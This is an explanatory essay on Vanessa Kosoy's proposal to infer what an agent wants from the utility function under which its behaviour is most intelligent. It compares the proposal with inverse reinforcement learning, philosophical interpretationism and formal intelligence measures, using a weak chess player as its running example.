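# Attributing preferences to an agent by asking what its behaviour is most intelligent at achieving

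## What does it mean to credit an agent with the preferences under which it is most intelligent?

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. It needs an account of what it is for a person to want something. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed one account, in which an agent wants whatever its behaviour is most intelligent at achieving.

Here, behaviour is intelligent at achieving an end if few other courses of action, whether equally simple or picked at random, would achieve it just as well. So to find out what someone wants, we consider different preference systems, which are rankings of outcomes and of gambles over them. We ask how hard the person's success would be to match under each system, and credit the person with the one under which it would be hardest.

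Such a procedure is meant to bridge the gap between facts about people and facts about what they value. Suppose an engineer has a complete map of somebody's neurons and a simulator that predicts what this brain will do on any input. She still doesn't know what an AI should bring about on the person's behalf. One participant in the original forum discussion pressed Kosoy on this point. The person will predictably forget a friend's birthday and misread a contract, and an assistant that took these mistakes as wishes would serve the person badly.

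Asking people what they value has limited use because they have poor access to their own values. Kosoy compared intuition to a noisy, low-bandwidth sensor. She also thought human concepts were far too complex to write down by hand. She wanted a mathematical operator that takes in a digitised agent, which might be an uploaded brain or just a set of chat logs, and returns a utility function. Anything specific to humans would come from the input, so one could also apply the operator to an animal, an alien or another AI.

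### The basic concepts

A weak chess player will serve as the example throughout. He plays only grandmasters, and he has lost every game.

His *policy* (π) is a rule that specifies what he does after every possible history of observations. It includes his reply to every sequence of moves, even those that have never come up in his games, so a record of his games shows only a small part of it.

A *utility function* (U) gives each outcome or history a number, higher for what is preferred. "Wants to win" can be the function that gives 1 to each win and 0 to each loss, and swapping the numbers gives "wants to lose". The general version assigns numbers to whole histories, since someone may care how a game went as well as how it ended. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) assigns a utility to each possible interaction history to widen the range of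 goals open to AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that no real computer could run.

His *prior* (ζ) consists of his initial beliefs about how the world may respond to his actions, expressed as probabilities. If he is sure that grandmasters overlook the four-move checkmate, he will bring his queen out at once, which is a sensible way to try to win given that belief.

*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a policy and a prior one can write it as

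E[U] = Σ P(h | π, ζ) · U(h),

where the sum runs over the possible histories h. If the player has one chance in 10,000 of winning, the expected utility of a game under "wants to win" is 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0, which is 0.0001.

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs, whatever those goals are. Someone who wants to lose a game as fast as possible and resigns before the first move is instrumentally rational, even if the goal is odd.

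*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function (a utility function broken up into scores for single steps) from observed behaviour. For example, a program might infer from recordings of a driver's journeys how much fuel she will burn to save a minute. Kosoy wants to make the same kind of inference, but she uses a different test for the right answer.

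The test relies on the link between intelligence and objectives. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* notes that people usually tie an agent's intelligence to its ability to succeed, and success implies some kind of objective. Scoring every agent by the same objective gives silly results, though. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives the example of a machine that only maximises the number of paperclips. It would be a fallacy to call the machine stupid because it makes so few staples. If an agent's own objective is known, the agent can be scored by that instead. Kosoy's proposal is for cases where the objective is unknown. It holds the agent fixed, varies the objective, and looks for the one at which the agent scores best.

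### The player who loses every game

All the frequencies from here on are invented. This example ignores draws and assumes that the player's true chance of beating a grandmaster is one in 10,000 and that he knows it. Over 200 games, he would have about a 98% chance of losing every one, so his record is unsurprising.

We can compare him with a million random players, each following some arbitrary rule for choosing among the legal moves. Nearly all of them move their pieces aimlessly. Three of the million, say, happen to have at least as good a chance of winning as he does.

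If he wants to lose, his expected utility is 0.9999 out of a possible 1. That score counts for little, because at least 999,997 of the random players lose as reliably as he does, and most of them lose more reliably. He ranks near the very bottom at losing because the little chess he knows makes him less likely to lose.

Measured against the goal of winning, the chess player does badly, with an expected utility of 0.0001. But only three random players in a million do as well, because random players almost never defend their king and see some of the simpler threats, as he does. The proposal therefore credits him with wanting to win.

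(The small chance of winning matters. If the player could never beat a grandmaster under any circumstances, he would tie with the feeblest random players under "wants to win", and the comparison would give nothing. One would then need a finer utility function, such as one that counts how many moves he holds out, or a prior that includes some weaker opponents.)

### Prediction, optimality and intelligence

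This criterion is easily confused with two others. One credits an agent with the preferences that best predict what it does, and the other with the preferences that make what it does most nearly optimal. A third candidate aim shows how the three criteria differ. The player takes whatever piece is on offer, so perhaps he wants to capture pieces.

The measure of prediction for each aim is how many of the player's next 100 moves match those a perfect pursuer of that aim would play. The measure of optimality is his expected utility as a share of the best anyone could get, assuming a perfect player would always win. The measure of intelligence is how many random players do at least as well as he does.

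| Supposed aim | Moves predicted, out of 100 | Share of the best possible result | Random players per million who do at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To lose | 3 | 99.99% | at least 999,997 |
| To capture pieces | 55 | 40% | 400 |
| To win | 20 | 0.01% | 3 |

(All figures invented.)

If we credit him with the preference that best predicts his moves, he wants to capture pieces. This is useful to know when playing against him, but it is doubtful as an account of his goal. He may well capture pieces because he believes, wrongly in many positions, that this is how one wins. A habit can predict someone's next move very well and still be a mistake given what he wants. One could improve the predictions under "wants to win" by adding a description of his faults, for instance that he looks one move ahead and overrates captures. But much of the predictive accuracy would then come from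 that description, and one would need an independent reason for calling these traits faults.

Optimality gives a worse answer, that he wants to lose. The criterion generally favours aims that are easy to achieve, so it would credit a stone with wanting to lie still. The extreme case is a utility function that gives every history the same number. Every policy is optimal for it, so it fits all agents perfectly and gives no information about any of them. Counting how many random players do as well as he does rules this function out, because all million of them do.

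Existing work in inverse reinforcement learning mostly relies on prediction or optimality. Some methods look for rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and then need a further rule to exclude trivial solutions. Others assume that the agent chooses well but with random slips, and look for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. For an expert, the choice of criterion may make little difference. A world champion's moves are close to the moves that win, he gets most of the possible wins, and hardly any random player could match him, so prediction, optimality and intelligence can all lead to the conclusion that he wants to win. The criteria give different answers for agents who are bad at getting what they want, as people are much of the time.

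However, the intelligence criterion alone would select a contrived utility function that rewards making exactly the moves this player makes in every position. This function predicts all 100 of his moves and makes him perfectly optimal, and presumably none of the million random players can match him at it, so it comes first in every column of the table. Every agent has a utility function like this, so counting random players can't be the whole method. The method also has to penalise utility functions that are as complicated as the behaviour they are supposed to explain, as Kosoy's later formal measures do.

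### Where the proposal comes from

Kosoy set out the idea in forum comments in the mid-2010s, in a discussion of how to make vague human concepts precise enough for an AI. She thought the solution would bypass those concepts entirely. One would point the AI at a human being, tell it that the human is an agent with a utility function, and tell it to maximise that function.

A critic replied that people have no utility function. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On holiday, they will pay to find out whether they got a job, even though the news can't change what they do before they get home. Nothing known about the brain suggests that people have a pristine utility function and implement it badly.

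Kosoy answered that an agent can pursue an aim even if it does so imperfectly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, often played moves that were less than ideal, but it is still fair to describe it as optimising for a win. She also imagined a chess program that chooses some moves by a crude rule such as "give check when you can", which saves time, and others by a slow search ten moves deep. Many of its choices would be poor, but its utility function would still be winning the game. Uncertainty makes the man on holiday nervous, which he dislikes, and a utility function can take account of that.

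She then claimed that one can define a utility function for any agent, but that the result is probably unstable for unintelligent agents and should be stable for intelligent ones. She didn't define "unstable", but the chess example suggests a reading. An aimless random player, scored against the rest, will typically rank near the middle at winning, at capturing and at losing. His best-scoring aim will lead by only a small margin, and a fresh draw of a million opponents could easily reverse the order. The weak player's figures were 3 for winning and 400 for capturing, and no ordinary redraw would reverse those. On this reading, the method always returns an answer, but the answer deserves attention only when the lead is large.

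The critic thought the first half of the claim trivial. If one describes each choice in enough detail, no two are the same, so one can always invent a utility function that recommends whatever the agent did. Kosoy replied that her utility functions ranged over possible universes, not choices, which she thought ruled out this construction. But she granted that simple utility functions might need more weight, and said that she did not yet have the final formula. The concession about simplicity was necessary because a possible universe includes the agent's behaviour, so a sufficiently complicated function over universes can reward that behaviour in all its detail.

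The formula she did offer was a sketch. Write I(A, U) for the intelligence of agent A as measured by utility function U, and let R be a random agent. Then the utility function of A is

U(A) = the U that maximises Pr[ I(A, U) > I(R, U) ].

The formula selects the U for which A is most likely to outscore an agent picked at random. With expected utility in place of I, this is the same calculation as in the chess example. The weak player outscores a random player with probability 0.999997 under "wants to win", and with probability at most 0.000003 under "wants to lose". Kosoy also suggested an alternative from statistical physics, in which I would play the role of energy in a system at a given temperature. This would presumably spread weight over many utility functions according to their scores, instead of selecting one.

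In a later exchange, she said she expected to have a rigorous definition of I before long, and that one could then ask for which utility function U a given agent A has high intelligence I(A, U). This wording is looser than the earlier formula. If I were plain expected utility, the weak player would score highly under "wants to lose", and the question would amount to the optimality criterion, with all its faults. The comparison with other agents has to be made either in the definition of I or in a separate step, as in the formula.

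Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on the other side of that exchange, doubted that maximising I(A, U) would lead to a satisfactory U. Kosoy left open whether the method should start with a probability distribution over utility functions, which would be a natural way to favour simple ones. She also left open whether U should be the only unknown, or whether the method must infer the agent's prior at the same time. The chess example avoided the problem of the unknown prior by stipulating that the player knows the odds. Without that stipulation, a player who brings the queen out on the second move might want to lose, or might want to win and think grandmasters never see the checkmate coming.

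## Why think that rationality reveals what someone wants?

Kosoy's proposal assumes that we can learn what a person wants by working out which aims his behaviour serves well. Philosophers have defended similar assumptions since the 1970s, mostly while trying to explain what beliefs and desires are. Their view, *interpretationism*, is that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpretable as having them. They disagree about what makes one interpretation better than another, and none uses quite the same test as Kosoy.

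### Solving for two unknowns

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary. The idea came from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had concluded that such an interpreter could never find a uniquely correct translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts.

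In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson held that an interpreter can only observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and when. Her evidence can't include detailed knowledge of his beliefs and intentions, because anyone who knew these would already have done most of the interpreting.

Suppose the weak chess player speaks such a language, and he says "damapa" whenever an opponent attacks his queen. The word probably means that the queen is in danger if that is what he believes at those moments, or that it is safe if he believes that instead. The interpreter needs to know his belief to work out the meaning, and the meaning to work out his belief, so she has to work out both together.

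Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should take the speaker to be consistent and mostly right about the things around him. She then assumes the player can see the attack on his queen, and this settles what "damapa" means. Davidson thought charity was unavoidable. If someone seems to believe that queens are made of water, grow on trees and can't move, it is no longer clear that his beliefs are about queens.

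The same difficulty arises with wants, because a choice depends on both what the chooser believes and what he wants, just as accepting a sentence depends on both what the speaker believes and what the sentence means. When the player brings his queen out on the second move, for example, we can explain the move by an odd aim or by an odd belief. Davidson modelled interpretation in general on decision theory, which lets us infer beliefs and utilities from choices.

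Charity in this simple form attributes too many true beliefs to people. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that if interpretation had to be charitable, sceptical worries about whether there is an external world would not arise, which he thought absurd. To take an everyday example, someone whose only chess book is full of misprints will have many false beliefs about chess, and a good interpreter should attribute those beliefs to them.

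### Reasonable beliefs and desires

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed for such errors. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He asked how the physical facts determine the rest. He imagined us knowing so much only to dramatise this question, and it didn't matter to him whether anyone could interpret Karl this way in practice.

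Part of his answer is a direct argument that rationality reveals wants. Belief and desire are concepts from our common-sense theory of persons, and one of that theory's platitudes is that people do what they think will get them what they want. If a state never led Karl to do what he thought would bring him money, it would not be a desire for money. So Karl's behaviour must more or less make sense given what he wants. But this shows only that rationality limits what we can ascribe to him, not that it leaves a single answer.

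Lewis listed six constraints, most of which concern language and two of which bear on desire. One is the *rationalisation principle*, under which we should ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for his behaviour. Of all the things he could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Behaviour here means bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers pushing a piece of wood. Describing that movement as threatening a bishop is already an interpretation.

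The other is a more careful principle of charity. Karl and the interpreter have lived different lives and seen different evidence, so she should not simply assign him her own opinions. Instead, some single method of learning from evidence should lead from her experiences to roughly her beliefs, and from Karl's experiences to roughly his. Similarly, some single set of basic values should yield roughly her desires when combined with her beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. The word "roughly" leaves room for the effects of upbringing, since Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

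Lewis also objected that Davidson's interpreter begins with sentences, and so makes too little use of what people do when they aren't talking. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, including speech. Kosoy's method is closer to Lewis's, since a policy covers everything the agent does.

We can apply Lewis's two principles to the player who loses every game. If he wants to win, his moves have the highest expected utility only if he has some false beliefs, such as that capturing pieces is nearly always the way to win. A beginner with his training would make these mistakes, so charity lets us attribute them to him. If he wants to lose, he must be unaware that he could resign. But he has seen other people resign, so charity doesn't let us attribute that ignorance to him. Charity also counts against the desire to lose, because few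 of us would have it in his place. Lewis's principles therefore lead us to conclude that he wants to win.

Kosoy's comparison with random players gives the same result without requiring an opinion about what beginners believe or what it is normal to want. This is an advantage with strange agents, such as a machine that only makes paperclips. Charity works poorly for such a machine, because we would have to presume that its basic values resemble ours.

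### Compact prediction

Daniel Dennett based his account on prediction. One can predict a chess computer's next move in three ways: by tracing the currents in its circuits, by relying on it to work as its designers intended, or by supposing that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called the third the *intentional stance*. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stich quotes him as counting some computers as intentional systems because this stance is the most efficient way to predict them.

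In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are real in the sense that they are real patterns in what people do. On his account, data contain a real pattern if one can describe them in fewer bits than it takes to list them in full. His main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict far ahead without computing every cell. She will sometimes be wrong, but she needs far less computation.

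The chess example shows how much this differs from Kosoy's test. If each position offers 30 legal moves, listing 100 of the weak player's moves takes about 491 bits. The hypothesis that he wants to capture pieces predicted 55 of them. We then only have to record which predictions fail and what he played instead, which takes about 318 bits, saving 173. The hypothesis that he wants to win predicted only 20 moves, and it saves about 30 bits. (Neither saving accounts for the bits needed to state the aim.) By this measure, the desire to capture pieces is the better attribution, whereas the comparison with random players favoured the desire to win.

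Dennett could deny that the player cares more about captures than about winning. The intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as desires, so he could say that the player wants to win and believes that captures win games. This predicts the same 55 moves, and also that the player will pass up a free rook if he notices a checkmate. However, most of the predictive success then comes from the false belief, and Kosoy's test does not count that.

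### Constituting the facts or reporting them

These philosophers usually make a stronger claim than that rational interpretation is a good way to find out what people want. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, explains the difference with a statement that everyone accepts: Karl has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the correct interpretation of him ascribes them. On the ordinary reading, the interpretation is correct because Karl has those beliefs and desires. Interpretationists instead say what makes an interpretation correct without mentioning what Karl really thinks, and then hold that he has his beliefs and desires because the correct interpretation ascribes them.

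Lewis took the second view, writing in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". Davidson also used the interpreter's position to draw conclusions about what belief is, a step that *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions. Dennett took the second view too, but he thought the patterns were only as real as their usefulness for prediction makes them. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor disagree. They hold that the contents of thoughts depend on how inner states are causally connected to the world, so a good interpretation is at most evidence of those contents.

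Kosoy's claim that one can *define* a utility function for any agent suggests that the best-scoring utility function is, by definition, what the agent wants. In that case, a brain scan could never show that the method had picked the wrong aim. An engineer could instead treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, which seems safer if an AI will act on the result.

Lewis's postscript includes a further qualification that the proposal lacks. He came to think we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for Karl's *kind*, even if it fits Karl badly. His example was a pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as having a particular number in memory because of what that state does in normal calculators of the same model. In a defective one, the state may do something else, but we would still say that the calculator has that number in memory. Similarly, a chess computer with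 a loose wire might throw away its queen in every game. By Lewis's standard, it may still want to win, because that is the best interpretation of computers of its model. Kosoy's method scores the faulty machine's policy by itself, so it might imply that the machine wants to lose its queen.

### Right behaviour, wrong insides

The philosopher Ned Block devised a well-known counterexample to accounts of the mind based only on behaviour. In it, programmers write down a sensible reply to anything a person could say at any point in any hour-long conversation. A machine stores all the replies and talks as well as a person, but only by looking up each reply in the list. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence.

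This objection applies to Kosoy's proposal. Suppose a table contains the weak player's reply to every possible sequence of moves. The table and the player have the same policy, so they get the same score under every utility function. The proposal therefore implies that the table wants to win if the player does. Penalising complexity makes no difference, because the length of the shortest program for a policy doesn't depend on how a particular machine stores it.

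Interpretationists can avoid attributing a human's beliefs and desires to a lookup table by considering its inner workings as well as its behaviour. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, agrees that a creature run by a lookup table is "as dumb as a toaster", even if it acts like a person and has a person's conscious experiences. He had earlier required each belief to correspond to a separate inner state, which the table lacks. But Adam Pautz pointed out that a person whose brain worked like an artificial neural network might have no such states, and would surely still have beliefs. Williams gave up the requirement and now holds that a creature's inner workings determine which kind of interpretation suits it. Some thinkers may have sentence-like states and others map-like ones, and one should look for the most rational interpretation of the suitable kind. On this view, the interpretations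 that suit a human don't apply to a lookup table.

A defender of Kosoy could add a similar condition, since a digitised brain includes inner workings as well as behaviour, or accept that the table wants to win in a thin sense of "want". The objection weakens the claim that the score constitutes wanting more than it weakens the method's practical use. People aren't lookup tables, so the score could still be good evidence of what they want.

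Thermostats are the opposite case, because we know how they work but their behaviour looks purposeful. A thermostat acts as though it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed that the heater would help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett complains that Dennett's account counts thermostats as having beliefs and desires. He proposes a *unity condition*, which says that we may attribute beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry fox might dig, climb, wait by a burrow or knock over a bin, and only its wanting food connects these episodes. Whenever a thermostat turns on the heater, the same strip of metal has bent in the same way, so we can explain all the episodes without mentioning desire.

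Comparing agents only with random ones would make the thermostat look more intelligent than the chess player. Suppose the heater can go on or off once a minute for 20 minutes, and only one of the roughly one million possible patterns keeps the room within half a degree of the target. Then one random switcher in a million does as well as the thermostat, while three random players in a million matched the chess player at winning. Comparing agents with equally simple policies corrects this. The rule "switch on when it is below 20 degrees" is hardly longer than a statement of the aim, so achieving the aim takes hardly more complexity than describing it. The fox's policy is much longer than "get food", so the two tests agree on these examples.

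### When interpretations tie

If the best interpretation of Karl makes it true that he wants something, we need to know what he wants when two interpretations are equally good. Some ties didn't trouble Davidson. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, reports that Davidson accepted there is no fact of the matter about what our words refer to. Dennett likewise allowed that two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to someone with equal success, and that no deeper fact would show which was right.

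Lewis accepted that when no interpretation meets every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and there is then no definite answer. A compulsive thief with confused desires may be such a case. But Lewis refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both meet every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he said, it would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a "credo" and gave no argument for it.

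In the *Postscripts*, Lewis suggested two ways to describe someone whose best interpretations conflict. We can ascribe to that person only what the interpretations agree on, or everything that any of them ascribes. An AI that has to act for the person should use the first. Suppose "wants to win" and "wants to hold out as long as possible" are equally good interpretations of a player. Both rank a win after 60 moves above a loss after ten, so an assistant can safely help the player towards the long win. But it has no basis for choosing between a quick win and a long defeat.

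### The bubble puzzle

Lewis himself found a method for producing ties. Williams illustrates it with an example in which Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. The obvious explanation is that he wants money and thinks hitting the seesaw will get it.

The perverse explanation is that Karl believes there is nothing but void more than a few hundred miles away. He wants money in a world like that, and doesn't care what happens in an ordinary world, which he is almost certain he doesn't live in. Everything inside his "bubble" looks and works as usual, so this Karl also hits the seesaw.

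The two explanations give exactly the same expected utilities. In one standard version of decision theory, the value of an action is

v(A) = Σ P(w | A) · V(w),

where V(w) is how much the agent values a possible world w, and P(w | A) is the probability he gives it if he does A. On the ordinary interpretation, Karl gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.99 and values being rich there at 10. He gives the bubble world a probability of 0.01 and values being rich there at 0. Hitting the seesaw is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0, which is 9.9. If we exchange both the probabilities and the values of the two worlds, we get 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 10, which is again 9.9.

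Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave a general recipe for finding different beliefs and values that fit the same behaviour. Group together all the worlds in which Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. What it is rational for him to do depends only on each group's total probability and average value. Within a group, we can swap the worlds' probabilities and values, and observing Karl's choices won't reveal the difference. Theorems that recover beliefs and utilities from choices don't prevent this, because they require choices over far more than anyone controls. As Williams remarks, nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over.

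Williams proved the result for cases with finitely many worlds, and showed that it still holds when experience leaves Karl uncertain of what he has seen. He also found a mistake in Lewis's sketch. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which weights background conditions the agent can't affect according to their overall probability, regardless of what he does. Suppose Karl is equally likely to hit the seesaw or leave it, and we swap only the worlds in which he hits it. The bubble then has an overall probability of about one half, and the value of hitting falls from 9.9 to 5. If someone had offered him a sure 7 to leave the seesaw alone, the two interpretations would predict different choices. Williams restored the value to 9.9 by swapping the entire bubble hypothesis with the ordinary one, including the worlds in which Karl does nothing.

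The puzzle applies to Kosoy's test. The exchange doesn't change the expected utility of any policy, including the random policies used for comparison, so both interpretations of Karl get the same score. If the utility function covers only Karl's own history of observations and actions, it can't even represent the difference between caring about distant things and caring about how they appear to him.

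Lewis's remedy was to make some contents more *eligible* than others. He held that we should presume people have beliefs and desires about fairly natural properties (roughly, those close to the basic properties of physics). In one of his examples, we should say that someone wants a long life, rather than that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He insisted that this presumption is part of what it is for a thought to have content, not a discovery about human psychology. Kosoy's penalty for complicated utility functions and priors has a partly similar effect. For example, a prior on which the laws of physics hold everywhere is presumably shorter to describe than one that also specifies where they stop holding.

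*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) proposes that the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes him most *substantively rational*. Substantive rationality is responding well to reasons, by believing what the evidence supports and wanting what there is reason to want. It is more demanding than *structural rationality*, which requires only coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs are consistent and he takes the means to his ends. The Karl who believes in the bubble is as coherent as anyone, but he has no evidence that the world ends a few hundred miles away, and no good reason to want money only if it does. The ordinary interpretation makes Karl more substantively rational, so on this proposal it is the correct one.

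David Chalmers suggested that coherence alone might be enough if perception already gave Karl's spatial concepts their ordinary meaning. Williams doubts this in *Reply to Critics*. A deviant spatial relation that matches the ordinary one everywhere inside the bubble would cause the same perceptions, so perception can't determine which of the two Karl is thinking about. Siantonas (2023) proposes another criterion, that the correct interpretation is the one under which the agent is best disposed to know things. This would also count against the bubble interpretation, since nobody can know that the world ends a few hundred miles away if it doesn't.

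Substantive rationality has a drawback, which Williams acknowledges. He has to treat facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as basic, in addition to the physical facts. He also grants that interpreting an alien would require an account of alien rationality, which we don't have.

The half of rationality that concerns belief isn't always enough to reveal what someone wants, though Kosoy might hope to use only that half, since a preference for simple priors goes some way towards capturing what evidence supports. Suppose a woman can send money to her son abroad, but never hears from him. She reasonably thinks the money would raise his chance of being well from 50% to 80%. If she values his being well at 10 and his being ill at 0, sending the money is worth 8 and keeping it is worth 5. But she might instead care nothing for her son, and simply value having sent the money at 8 and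 having kept it at 5. Her beliefs are equally sensible in both cases, each of her possible policies has the same expected utility under both utility functions, and the second function is no more complicated than the first.

If there were a dozen ways to help him, the second function would need a separate value for each, and the function that values the son would be simpler. With only one way, the two are equally simple. An AI acting on the second function would send the money and ignore a cheaper way to save his life. Williams can say that a mother has reason to care about her son and hardly any to care about a bank transfer as such. But an engineer who builds this judgement into the method is relying on her own view of what is worth wanting, when she had hoped to learn from the mother's behaviour what the mother wants.

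## How can intelligence be measured relative to a preference system?

Kosoy's test needs a number for how hard it would be to match an agent's success under a given utility function. Counting random chess players gives a rough estimate, but it ranks the contrived utility function first and doesn't account for how simple the rival players are. Kosoy's later measures correct both faults, building on three older ideas developed for other purposes.

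### The margin over other actions

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed an agent that already behaves optimally. They worked out which reward functions would make its policy optimal, and found far too many, including the one that gives zero everywhere. To choose among them, they preferred the reward function under which the agent would lose most by acting differently. For each state s the agent can be in, they compared the action it takes with the best alternative, and added up the differences:

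M(R) = Σ [ Q(s, the agent's action) − max Q(s, any other action) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The best reward function R is the one with the largest margin M.

Suppose a cat can go to its bowl, go to the windowsill or stay put, and it always goes to the bowl. A reward of 1 for the bowl and 0 for everything else gives a margin of 1. If the windowsill is worth 0.9 instead, the margin falls to 0.1, and if everything is worth 0, the margin is 0. The method therefore assigns the cat a preference for the bowl alone.

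Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the margin by ten, so Ng and Russell capped the size of the rewards. They also subtracted a penalty that grows with the total size of the rewards, because they thought a reward function that rewards only a few states is simpler. Kosoy's measures also penalise complicated utility functions, but define simplicity differently.

The margin suits agents that are good at getting what they want. If the weak chess player wants to win, he could often do better with another move, so many of the differences are negative. For larger problems, Ng and Russell allowed these negative differences but counted them double. The margin also ignores how many alternatives there are, measuring only how much worse they are. Someone who presses the right one of two buttons has a margin of 1 over the next-best action, and so does someone who enters the one combination in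 a million that opens a safe.

### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure in 2008 that separates these two cases. It uses the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. The agent's *optimisation power* is log₂(1/share), so it rises by one bit each time the share halves. Pressing the right button takes one bit of optimisation, and opening the safe takes about 20.

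We can convert the weak chess player's invented figures to bits in the same way, counting players instead of outcomes. Only three random players in a million match him at winning, so he scores 18.3 bits for winning. He scores 11.3 bits for capturing pieces and almost none for losing.

Measuring intelligence by counting outcomes gives credit for luck. A lottery winner gets a one-in-14-million outcome, and so scores nearly 24 bits. Kosoy avoids this by counting policies and judging each by its expected utility, so everyone who buys one ticket scores the same, whether or not they win. She notes that if the utility function and prior are fixed, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies as the outcomes and more weight on simple policies.

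Yudkowsky's measure takes the ranking of outcomes as given. If we search for the ranking that gives the most bits, we get the contrived one again, because it gives at least 20 bits and winning gives only 18.3. We therefore need to subtract a penalty for the complexity of the ranking.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures the complexity of an object x by its *description complexity* K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

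They wanted to measure how well an agent can achieve goals across many environments. An environment μ sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

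The weights favour agents that expect simple explanations to be true. If we ask someone to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we expect them to say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but we would find 58 an odd answer.

We can't use Υ to find out what an agent wants, because the agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns reward. The chess computer Deep Blue has a clearer aim than most machines, but it gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

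Legg and Hutter also suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex. By this standard, a very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Kosoy's formula uses this notion of difficulty, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights each environment by its own complexity.

The length of a program, and therefore K, depends on the language it is written in (formally, on a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program). This matters little for K itself, because a program in one language can run in another using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. But Υ adds up rewards with weights that depend on K, and a change of language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the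 effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the languages were simple. Kosoy set out to avoid this weakness.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the results can be if we allow any language. For a policy such as "do nothing", they construct a language that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises Υ, uses the weights as its prior, so with this language it is nearly certain that any action would forfeit all future reward.

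Suppose we build the trap with a threshold of 0.01. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, because it expects at most about 0.0099 from anything else. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because it would have to act to find out. In another of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, but its prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

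An AIXI with such a prior can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible Υ when measured in an ordinary language, while "do nothing" can score as close as one likes to the highest when measured in the rigged language. One could require each language to have a short translator to some standard language, but as Leike and Hutter say, one would still have to choose the standard. The problem remains, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

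Even in a sensible language, simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet together they barely affect an agent's Υ.

### How long a program it takes to do as well

Kosoy wanted to tell from a policy alone whether it pursues a goal, and which one. She first considered testing whether the policy is optimal for some utility function and prior. Every policy passes this test, either with a utility function contrived to fit it or with a prior under which deviating from the policy leads to disaster, as in Leike and Hutter's trap. So the utility function and prior must be much simpler than the policy they explain.

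The easier case is the one where we already know the agent's prior ζ. Kosoy's measure is then

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ with E[U | π′, ζ] ≥ E[U | π, ζ].

The calculation starts with a utility function U and the expected utility of the agent's policy π under U. Among all policies π′ that do at least as well, the shortest program has length min K(π′). Subtracting K(U), the number of bits needed to state U, gives a score for U. The final value is the highest score over every computable U ("sup" is short for supremum, which here is in effect the maximum). Any U that reaches or nearly reaches it is a candidate for what the agent wants.

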